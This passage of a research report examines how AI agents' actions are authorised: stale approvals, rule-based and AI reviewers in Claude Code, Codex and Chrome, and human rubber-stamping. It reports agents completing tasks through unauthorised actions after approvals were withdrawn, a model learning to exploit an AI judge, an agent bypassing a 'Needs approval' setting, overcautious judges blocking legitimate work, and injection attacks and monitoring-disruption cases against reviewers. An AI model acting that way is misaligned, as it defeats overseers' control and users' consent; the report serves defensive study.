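The collection shows that such faults reach released software, but not how common they are. Thirteen of the 17 advisories come from OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro left out four others whose classification was disputable. Most of the fixes make the product check one more fact when the action runs. Two widely used toolkits, LangChain and OpenHands, still run an approved action without rereading the approval or the facts behind it.

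### What agents do when an approval changes

The executor's check would be less important if the agent noticed the change and stopped by itself. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 18 tasks on simulated services. The instructions told each model to act only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, Santos-Grueiro withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions. The model then received either no signal, a factual notice of the change, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table counts the runs in which the model completed the task through an unauthorised action, on services with no protection of their own.

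| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because its provider's safety filter refused many of the requests, so its results come from a selected set of tasks.

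In most of the runs counted in the first column, the models had no way to discover the change, so the column doesn't show that they knowingly broke the rule. In the 14 runs where their ordinary tools could have revealed the change, GPT-5.6 still completed eight without authorization and Sonnet completed nine.

When they received a notice, the three larger commercial models almost always held back. Twelve of Qwen's 15 failures happened because it sent the final action together with the preparatory step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only the models that used it. GPT-5.6 checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet did so in 12 and Qwen never did.

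In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), agents working from a remembered policy broke the current one in 120 of 240 cases, while agents that reread it did so once, so making agents reread the rules before they act looks worthwhile. But an approval can still change after the agent last checks it. In 23 LangChain runs, Santos-Grueiro changed the facts after the model had requested an action and before the software carried it out. The model had no turn in between, so it could not have responded to the new facts. LangChain made all 28 unauthorised changes, while a version with the last-moment check refused them all.

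#### Publishing code after a withdrawn approval

The same pattern appeared in longer tasks. Agents running on OpenHands fixed bugs in a real software library, tested the fixes and published them. A release service held separate approvals for production (the version customers use) and staging (a trial version). In some runs, the service withdrew the production approval without notice after the agent read it.

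| GPT-5.6, Fable and Sonnet together | Runs | Published to production |
|---|---|---|
| Approval intact, full check | 12 | 12 |
| Approval withdrawn, service checks only the code's version | 12 | 12 |
| Approval withdrawn, service also checks the approval | 12 | 0 |

The gap between 12 and zero follows from the set-up, because a service that ignores approvals can't detect a missing one. The agents' behaviour is more informative. None of them looked up the approval's status before trying to publish, although the instructions named a command for it. After the refusal, they published to staging in 11 of the 12 runs, as the instructions allowed, and stopped in the other. The refusal therefore didn't lead these agents to look for a way around the check, though they had a permitted alternative. Qwen and Gemma rarely got as far as publishing, so their runs provide little evidence.

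In all 12 runs where code went to production without approval, the code passed its tests, so a company that judged its agents only by finished work would have counted those runs as successes. Existing benchmarks have the same weakness. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew approvals during three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, the official scorer gave full credit for all 13 unauthorised changes because it checks only the final state of the database.

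### What the check costs

CommitGate added 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds to the typical time needed to check a justification, and less than a millisecond on average to a complete process of 47 to 57 milliseconds. These increases exclude the time spent on reservations, because the simpler program used for comparison also used them. Issuing and using a reservation took up most of the process. Putting the approval and payment services on separate machines in the same data centre zone added another 2.4 to 3 milliseconds, but all these delays are negligible for an invoice that waits an hour for a manager.

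Extra checks can prevent wrong actions but leave more work for staff. In *Deny Without Disabling*, a check of the policy's version eliminated the last wrong action by agents that had already reread the policy, but it accepted only 83 of the 120 actions that the agents should have taken. Staff would have to deal with the other 37.

### What the proofs assume

Santos-Grueiro used Lean to prove that, in a mathematical model of the system, every action that takes effect has a complete and current justification at that moment. Other proofs show that nobody can use a reservation twice or for a different action, and that the τ + 2ε limit holds. They rest on several assumptions:

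- Every protected action goes through the executor, which checks and acts in one indivisible step.
- The policy lists every fact that matters.
- The services that vouch for the facts are honest, give each justification a unique identifier and never attach an approval to a record version it wasn't given for.
- Nobody can forge a signature, and a record never returns to an earlier version number.
- Each clock stays within the stated error.

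Santos-Grueiro also proved that some of these assumptions are necessary by constructing cases that fail without them. If the policy omits a fact, for example, the executor can make a forbidden payment while following every step correctly. The proofs don't cover crashes, policy changes or whether the actual programs match the model.

The reservation proofs allow a withdrawn approval to remain usable until the reservation expires, so they don't guarantee that the manager's consent is still in force when the money moves. In the experiments, approvals changed during a reservation's lifetime only on a simulated clock, where a reservation issued at tick 10 still worked at tick 12 even though the approval had been withdrawn at tick 11.

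The proof against pooling depends on a condition about record versions, and neither prototype that passes approvals between services meets it. In one of them, the evidence contains the version number the agent saw, and the tests set this to the version the approval covered. To meet the condition in the invoice example, the approval service would have to take the version number from its own record of what the manager approved.

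## Automated approvers: fixed rules and AI reviewers

An exact and current approval ensures that the company pays only what its approvers accepted, but they can still accept a bad payment. The policy service makes most approval decisions, using fixed rules, an AI model's judgment or both.

### What a fixed rule catches

A short rule for the accounts department might look like this:

1. Refuse the payment if the supplier isn't in the register or the company has already paid the invoice.
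2. Refuse it if the amount exceeds the purchase order.
3. Send it to a manager if the amount exceeds 10,000 euros or the account has been in the register for less than thirty days.
4. Otherwise, allow it.

The 48,000-euro transfer always goes to the manager at step 3, however persuasive the bank notice is, because the rule uses only the fields of the request and the company's own records. An accountant can read the rule, and a programmer can test it on last year's payments before using it.

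Suppose a user tells the agent to pay the week's small invoices but to hold back one from a pump supplier until the supplier replaces two broken pumps. The agent overlooks the condition and pays the supplier 7,200 euros. The payment satisfies the whole rule because the supplier is in the register, its account is years old, the amount matches the purchase order and the payment is below the limit. But the company has lost its leverage over the supplier. Adding a condition to block disputed invoices would have stopped the payment only if somebody had recorded the dispute, and the user mentioned it only in a message to the agent.

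*ToolGuardian* (2026), a design for rule-based checks on agents, warns that "determinism is not the same as correctness". In *trajectory-judge* (2026), for example, eight fixed rules caught two thirds of the known faults in records of agents' work and raised no false alarms on clean runs. They caught none of the cases where an agent used the wrong tool, because no rule covered the order of steps. A rule added afterwards caught all 50 of those cases, but it also flagged 27 of 47 agent runs that the original eight had passed. Adding a rule to close a gap can therefore create many new refusals.

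Rules also work better on a typed payment request than on a computer command, which an agent can disguise, as in Jing's experiment.

### What an AI reviewer adds

An AI reviewer can compare the 7,200-euro payment with the user's sentence about the pumps, even if nobody foresaw such a case. However, its errors are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule.

Some AI judges flag far too many legitimate actions as violations. *PROBE* (2026), a study of how to audit agents for policy violations, compared an AI judge with human reviewers on 207 cases. The judge found violations in 77% of them and the humans in 20%. It raised 121 false alarms and missed four violations. A payment system that relied on this judge would block most legitimate payments.

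Another model can also learn to exploit a judge's errors. *PROBE* trained a second model, partly on the judge's verdicts, to get agents to violate policies. During training, the number of violations the judge reported for one policy rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed check of whether the agent had changed data without confirmation found that none of them were real. The model had learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged. An agent trained against its own approver might instead learn to produce bad payments that the approver accepts.

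### How Claude Code's reviewer decides

The best-documented AI reviewer in wide use is the one in Claude Code's auto mode. It handles a proposed action in up to four steps:

1. **Permission rules.** Fixed rules let through tools that only read, edits inside the project folder and anything the user has narrowly permitted, such as running a code formatter. Everything else goes to the reviewer.
2. **Fast filter.** An AI model answers with a single token, yes or no, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it finds no problem, the action runs.
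3. **Reasoning.** If the filter flags the action, the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully first. This second answer decides.
4. **Refusal.** The agent receives the reason for a refusal and an instruction to find a safer way, not a way around the block.

The model follows a written policy with more than twenty default rules that block actions such as destroying data, sending it outside, weakening security or skipping a review. It checks the action against those rules, then looks for exceptions, then determines whether the user authorised the action. The policy treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised. A question such as "Can we fix this?" does not count as permission to make the fix.

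Anthropic also tells the reviewer model to judge an action by what it would do, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should evaluate the script's contents as well as the harmless-looking command that starts it.

### Restricting what the reviewer sees

The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations and the results that tools return.

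Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer prevents the agent from talking it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved the payment earlier. Hiding the tool results prevents planted instructions from reaching the reviewer directly. In the invoice example, the reviewer would see the instruction "pay the invoices due this week" and a request to send 48,000 euros to a certain account. It wouldn't see the bank notice, so text planted there could still mislead the agent but not the reviewer.

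Anthropic also varied what the reviewer could read. When the reviewer read the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on cases of overreach, possibly because the agent's framing influenced its judgment. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had clearly requested.

Anthropic accepts that this restriction prevents the reviewer from seeing where some details came from. If the user never mentioned "job abc123", the reviewer can't tell whether the agent found that name in a query or invented it. Similarly, it couldn't see whether the account number came from the supplier register or from a stranger's email, but a simple fixed rule can fill this gap by comparing the number with the register.

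The design also places great trust in whatever arrives as a user message. *Ajar* (2026), a test of several defences, had an agent propose preselected actions and recorded auto mode's decisions. Auto mode allowed every action that the user's message contained an instruction to take. That is reasonable if a user wrote the message. But if the company's software pastes each supplier's email into the user's message, a supplier can authorise the agent's actions. Helper agents raise the same problem, because a helper receives the main agent's instructions as if they came from a user. Anthropic therefore checks a delegation before the helper starts.

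Who wrote the information a reviewer reads may matter more than how much it reads. Since March, Anthropic has given the reviewer more information without letting the agent supply it. The reviewer now sees the current state of the project's files before a command that could discard unsaved work. Before the agent publishes code, the system checks whether the destination is public or private.

### The results from March 2026

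Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The table compares the fast filter alone with the complete process.

| Test set | Error | Filter alone | Filter and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | False denials | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real cases of overreach | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

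On the real actions, the reasoning step cut wrongly blocked actions from about 850 to 40, but it also let through 39 more of the 1,000 leaks. Some increase in misses was inevitable because the step reviews only actions the filter has blocked, so it can allow those actions but can't catch leaks the filter missed. Anthropic accepts the extra misses because ordinary actions vastly outnumber dangerous ones, and people tend to turn off a check that wrongly blocks one in every twelve actions.

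The 17% figure is the most relevant one for a well-meaning agent, but also the least certain. It is based on 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed. There are more leak cases, but they are artificial.

### When a vague instruction passes for consent

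In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the agent was about to do something dangerous, such as deleting something or overwriting a project's history, but mistook something the user had said for permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite history, which the request didn't mention. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's earlier approval of one similar action as covering the new one. Anthropic tried to correct this by rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt.

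The same mistake in the accounts department would be to read "sort out the pump supplier" as consent to pay its invoice.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) separately tested this weakness by giving Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous requests, such as cancelling jobs or clearing out old files, where only certain targets were permitted. Of the 253 actions that followed, 36.8% were file edits that never reached the reviewer. Counting those, auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond the permitted targets. This figure is compatible with Anthropic's 17%, because ordinary users are seldom so consistently vague. But it shows that the miss rate depends heavily on how clearly people write, which can't be controlled by any setting in the reviewer.

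LLM reviewers may check permissions better when the user's request states exactly what the agent is allowed to do. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports this improvement on the same 128 tasks. A user who writes "pay invoices 311 to 318 and nothing else" leaves a reviewer much less to interpret.

### Outside tests of auto mode

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most of its paid plans in August 2026, after two outside companies had tested it in collaboration with Anthropic. Anthropic also compared auto mode with 1,053 paid human testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands.

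Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding work. It shared some of the successful attacks with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it the extra facts about files and destinations. Apollo then retested the reviewer on both the shared attacks and others it had withheld, and the overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

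The attacks that Anthropic never saw are the better evidence, because a developer can always fix the examples it has seen. The stronger reviewer also improved on these new attacks, catching about half of those it had previously missed and missing about 2% of those it had previously caught. Anthropic cautions that the 7% applies to attacks built to defeat the reviewer and is not an estimate for ordinary use.

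Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each, using attacks it had prepared against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A successful attack would have caused harm such as fraud or a leak of private data.

| Model and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| Recent Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
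| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The absence of successful attacks is weak evidence that the reviewer works, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack without it and left it almost nothing to stop. The test also covered only 72 scenarios. If 4% of all such scenarios worked, a sample of that size would still include none of them about one time in twenty. The comparison with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, is also limited. Trajectory Labs replaced both companies' browser tools with its own, which left out the safeguards built into the originals, and OpenAI released a new version of auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

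Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a disaster in coding-agent security that year, welcomed the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Instead, later that month the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported attacks on Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four runs out of five, according to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026). Five runs are too few to estimate the success rate, but they show that it isn't zero for an attacker who targets the current system.

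### Codex: review at the boundary

OpenAI released auto-review for Codex in April 2026. The agent acts freely inside a sandbox, which here also limits network connections, and a separate reviewing agent considers only requests to go beyond it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

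*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reviewer is separate because training pushes the main agent to complete tasks, so it may treat an approval as another obstacle. The reviewer's only task is to decide whether to approve the action.

OpenAI shows its reviewer more than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer typically sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, and relevant tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. It could therefore discover that an account number came from an email, which Claude Code's reviewer couldn't. But the email's author and the agent could both try to influence the reviewer through the text it reads.

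OpenAI's published results are good but omit sample sizes. The reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that users had also approved. It caught 90.3% of synthetic cases of overreach and 99.3% of synthetic prompt injections that tried to run hostile code or send data out. Across all types of injection, including deletion and tampering, it caught 90.2%, and OpenAI considers most of the remaining cases too minor to matter. The 9.7% miss rate for overreach is lower than Anthropic's 17%, but Anthropic used real cases and OpenAI used synthetic ones, so these figures are not enough to rank the two reviewers.

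Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. OpenAI has since changed the system. In August it adopted stricter defaults for models with strong hacking abilities, according to *Cyber-Capable Models and the Evaluation Containment Problem* (2026). In October it revised a review check after two internal coding runs exposed ways to disrupt the monitoring of agents, and no automatic control stopped either run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026).

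### Chrome: a reviewer that never reads the web

*Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Google's User Alignment Critic, a separate Gemini model that checks each action a browser agent proposes. Because the agent reads untrusted text from the web, the critic receives only a description of the action, with no unfiltered web content. If it decides the action doesn't serve the user's goal, it vetoes the action and the agent has to plan again.

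| What the reviewer gets | Claude Code | Codex | Chrome |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent's explanations | No | Visible messages only | No |
| Tool results or web pages | No | Yes, shortened | No |
| Actions reviewed | Those the permission rules don't settle | Those that would leave the sandbox | Every proposed action |

Chrome uses fixed checks alongside the critic. The browser accepts a web address composed by the agent only if the address is already publicly known, because the agent could otherwise hide private data in it. Chrome also asks for the user's confirmation on sites listed as sensitive, such as banks. The agent can sign in through the browser's password manager if the user consents, but it never receives the password.

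The rule for payments was looser at first. In December 2025, Parker wrote that the agent "will try to" pause before a purchase, and a mix of fixed and AI checks decided when. By August 2026, *Future Mode Part 2* (Berschadski, 2026) described explicit human approval as a requirement before any financial transaction. Neither Parker nor Berschadski gives a miss rate for the critic, so strictly limiting the information it receives is a sensible design, but there is no published evidence of how well it works.

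### Combining rules and models

A company can add an AI reviewer to its rules in two ways. The reviewer can object to payments the rules would allow, which reduces misses but increases false denials. Or it can approve payments that would otherwise go to a person, which saves work but adds misses.

*AgentTrust* (2026) tested the effect of adding objections from an AI judge, which reviewed every action that fixed rules hadn't blocked. The judge caught dangerous actions that the rules had missed, but false denials rose from 2.1% to 4.8% on an independent test set and from 2.3% to 9% on the developers' own. Many of the extra refusals were reasonable, given that the judge had no information about the project or its policies. *AgentTrust* suggests asking the judge only about cases the rules flag as doubtful. That would cost less, but the judge would have no chance to catch a payment like the one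 to the pump supplier.

Meta lets an AI reviewer approve some code changes. Its system, RADAR, first runs safety checks and calculates a risk score. The AI reviewer can then approve a low-risk change without a person, while people still review risky ones, as InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) explains.

A system can also combine the two methods in one decision. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), a model turns a written policy into yes-or-no questions and a fixed formula. For each proposed action, a reviewer answers the questions and the formula produces the verdict. For the pump invoice, the questions might be whether the user asked for this payment and whether the user set a condition that nobody has met yet. Ordinary code works out facts such as dates and totals from the records. A model also wrote that code, and at first the code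 wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct changes in a set of airline customer-service tasks. After the model reviewed examples of the flagged changes, the rate fell to 1.4%. A company can test and correct code this way before relying on it, which is harder with a judgment that a model makes anew each time.

Oracle has built a prototype that allows an action only if it fits the user's request and company policy permits it. If a user asks to see a sales report, the agent can't delete it, even if the user has permission to, because deletion isn't part of the request. The agent also can't read another team's report if company policy forbids that, even though reading reports resembles the request.

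For supplier payments, the final word could be divided like this:

| Question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Is the supplier registered, the invoice unpaid and the amount within the purchase order? | Fixed rules |
| Must a manager approve? | Fixed rules; the AI reviewer can add this requirement but not remove it |
| Does the payment fit what the user asked for? | The AI reviewer, unless a person overrules its refusal |
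| Has the supplier really changed banks? | The manager, after calling the supplier |

An AI reviewer that can only refuse or refer a payment gives an attacker no new way to steal, even if it is easily misled. Products don't always limit the reviewer in this way. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user's request can't override "hard denies", which cover actions such as sending secrets outside. But the AI reviewer has to recognise these actions, so the denial is only as reliable as the reviewer's judgment. A network block on unknown destinations would not depend on that judgment.

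People also need to know when a model has decided for them. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. When they set a tool in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes used it without asking them, once to create an email draft. The only ways they found to prevent this were to block the tool or withdraw its access. A manager who chose that setting for a payment tool would believe that every payment was waiting for approval.

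People need a way to correct the reviewer's false denials without disabling it. Codex lets the user approve a single retry of a specific refused action. The reviewer receives the approval and reconsiders the action, but it can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

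## Human approvers and rubber-stamping

The accounts manager is there to catch payments that the policy service can't assess, such as one to an account named in a forged bank notice. This works only if the manager examines each payment, but people who approve requests all day often stop examining them. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of how often people catch a dangerous request among routine ones.

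### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

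The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed the same.

Fatigue is the natural explanation for this decline, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue also can't explain most of the misses, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in their sessions.

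The artificial setting probably made the testers less careful than people at work. They weren't protecting their own files, and they may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the commands were clearly dangerous, while a forged bank notice can look entirely normal, so an accounts manager has a harder judgment to make.

A catch rate also means little without a false-denial rate, since a reviewer who refused everything would have caught all 1,053 commands. Anthropic doesn't report false denials for either side in this study. In its March tests, the complete AI review wrongly blocked only 0.4% of real actions, so the reviewer probably didn't reach 89% by refusing almost everything.

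### Signs of habit in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Neither this figure nor the 93% it reported earlier proves much by itself. Users' rejection of 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval is more informative, because it suggests that they push back when they have something substantial to judge. But people also reject plans because they would prefer a different approach, so differences in attention don't explain the whole gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates.

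Many users avoid some or all of the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off, and by June 2026 about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) studied 290 public reports of agents that damaged or leaked files, or could have done so. The user's review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, it might name a setup script but not show the script's contents. People mostly publish such reports when something has gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often careless approval does harm.

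Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm, meaning harm at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

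These shares are calculated only from sessions that already looked suspicious. Users also chose their own mode. If people with riskier work prefer to approve each action themselves, manual approval would look worse than it is. The comparison therefore supports the controlled study but isn't enough evidence by itself.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, because auto mode lets its agents work longer without interruption. It reports that business customers who adopted auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. Willison accepted that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that the AI reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also doubted that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which an outside software package includes instructions for the agent to run a malicious setup tool. A person would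 probably approve that command too, since it looks like an ordinary setup step.

### What a person adds to the AI reviewer

Anthropic reports that the AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that the testers refused only six that the AI reviewer allowed. The other two combinations follow by subtraction:

| | AI reviewer blocked | AI reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
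| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring consent from both the human and the AI reviewer would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands (89.6%). The AI reviewer alone stopped 89%, so the human added about half a percentage point. Adding the AI reviewer to a human approver would have cut the share missed from 86.4% to 10.4%.

If the testers and the AI reviewer had erred independently, both would have missed about 100 commands (910 × 116 / 1,053). They actually both missed 110, which gives a correlation of only about 0.09. But the testers refused only 5.2% of the commands that the AI reviewer missed, where the company would need them most, compared with 14.6% of those it caught, perhaps because both noticed the most obvious dangers.

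Removing this overlap would barely have helped. If the two had made fully independent errors, the testers would have caught about 16 of the AI reviewer's 116 misses instead of six, and together they would have stopped 90.5%. An approver who caught half of those misses would have raised the combined rate to 94.5%.

The extra catches also take a lot of time. The testers judged about 176 dangerous commands for each one that only they caught. If one prompt in a thousand is dangerous and every prompt takes five seconds to answer, a company's staff would spend about 244 hours answering prompts for each extra catch.

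These figures come from people who answered a stream of routine prompts, and Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A manager who sees three unusual payments a day might do much better than the testers. But that manager would know an automated check had already looked at the payments, which creates a different problem.

### Relying on the automated check

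*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Psychologists studied this bias in aviation long before AI agents existed.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment with 80 students who did a simplified flying task. They kept a symbol on a moving target, watched gauges and reported their position at certain points on a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were.

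The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average, although the correct information was on the same screen.

The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. It did harm mainly when it failed. A message such as "the policy service found no problem" could affect an accounts manager in the same way, speeding up the review of most payments but discouraging the manager from examining the frauds that the service had missed.

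### Why people miss rare dangers

People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists explain this by distinguishing between how well an approver can tell good cases from bad ones and how suspicious the approver must be before refusing.

Suppose a manager gives each payment a suspicion score. Genuine payments score 0 on average and fraudulent ones score 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The manager refuses every payment that scores above some threshold.

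| Threshold | Frauds approved | Genuine payments refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% |
| 3.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

The manager is equally good at recognising fraud in all three rows, and only the threshold differs. If a share p of payments is fraudulent, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is 1 + ½ ln((1 − p)/p). This equals 1 when half of all payments are fraudulent and 3.3 when 1% are. At the 1% rate, a manager who uses this threshold will approve 90% of the frauds.

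That is bad for the company, because the two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. If approving a fraud costs 99 times as much as refusing a genuine payment, the best threshold at 1% fraud is 1 again. Rubber-stamping can therefore come from responding sensibly to the wrong goal, as well as from laziness.

Experiments support this account. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications in which people searched images for a target. When targets became rare, people needed much more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. Professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, didn't shift significantly less than novices. The average shift may be exaggerated, since small studies tended to report larger ones.

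People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a simulated baggage search in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (Mitroff and Biggs) analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening and found that players were very poor at detecting extremely rare items.

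Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift when people learned after each search whether they had been right. When targets are rare, this feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. An accounts manager may likewise conclude that there was nothing to find each time an approved payment causes no trouble.

The size of the effect could differ for payments and commands, because judging them is a different task from searching an image. But Anthropic's testers were in a similar position, with one dangerous prompt in a session of mostly ordinary ones.

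### Whether a second person helps

If two testers in Anthropic's study had judged each command independently, at least one would have refused about 25% of the commands. Matching the AI reviewer would take about 15 independent testers. People who share a task influence each other, so these figures may be too optimistic.

Skitka tested this directly by comparing 48 students who worked alone with 48 pairs. In each pair, one student acted as pilot and pressed all the buttons. The other helped watch for events while solving multiplication problems, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The automated aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

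On average, participants missed 1.85 of the events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions, and having a second person made no significant difference to either number. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction had no effect, and neither did telling participants that they must verify. Only an explanation of automation bias helped. Participants who received it followed 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but they missed just as many events.

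The co-pilot could warn the pilot but couldn't block anything, so the experiment tested an adviser rather than an approver. It therefore doesn't show that requiring a second person's consent is useless. With 96 crews, it could also have missed a small benefit.

#### Double-checking in hospitals

Nurses' double checks are closer to a second approval. Many hospitals require two nurses to verify certain drugs before a patient receives them. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers followed 298 nurses in a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses.

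The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and the nurses nearly always did one. But only 36 of the checks, about 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning one nurse shared information that could influence the other. The required checks were not significantly associated with fewer or less serious errors. In an accounts department, a colleague who writes "I've called the supplier and it's all fine, please approve" primes the manager's review in the same way.

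When nurses chose to do a second check that the rules didn't require, the odds of an error were 29% lower. They may have checked more carefully because they had a reason to, but they may also have chosen doses or moments with a lower risk of error. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

When two nurses sign for a medication check, their signatures don't show how well they checked. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists reasons nurses don't follow the procedure, including interruptions, heavy workloads and a belief that the risk is low. Even a completed check can miss an error. *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations* recorded 29 errors that nurses could have stopped at the double check. All 29 reached the simulated patient, and in 14 of them the nurses checked the step that was wrong but didn't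 notice the error.

*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), an earlier systematic review, found too little evidence to conclude that two checks prevent more errors than one. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), an American safety organisation, replied in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them*. It agreed that high-quality studies are scarce but argued that hospitals should keep using independent checks judiciously. The two positions are compatible because hospitals rarely carry out the independent checks that ISMP defends.

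#### Two people looking for the same thing

Laboratory search experiments give mixed results. Chen and Howe describe an earlier experiment in which two people searching the same images missed as many rare targets as the better of the two would have missed alone. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the pair worked together, so their judgments weren't independent.

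*In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) examines whether people miss a target because of something about the image or by chance. The analysis covered 34 people who searched for a letter T among Ls and saw each display twice, without being told. They missed 22% of the targets when the letters were spread out. On a scale from 0 (a second miss is independent of the first) to 1 (people miss the same targets again), the result was 0.20 for spread-out letters and 0.30 for letters in tight clusters.

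A second look should therefore help with such errors. If a person misses 22% of targets on each look and the score is 0.20, they would miss about 8% of targets on both looks. But Wolfe and colleagues showed each display to the same person twice, and half of the displays contained a target.

Even if the approvers' errors stay independent, much of this benefit can disappear when fraud is rare, because rarity makes both approvers less attentive. In the earlier illustration, two managers with a threshold of 1 would both approve only 2.5% of frauds. If frauds are so rare that each manager's threshold drifts to 3.3, both would approve about 82%.

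### Giving the approver better evidence

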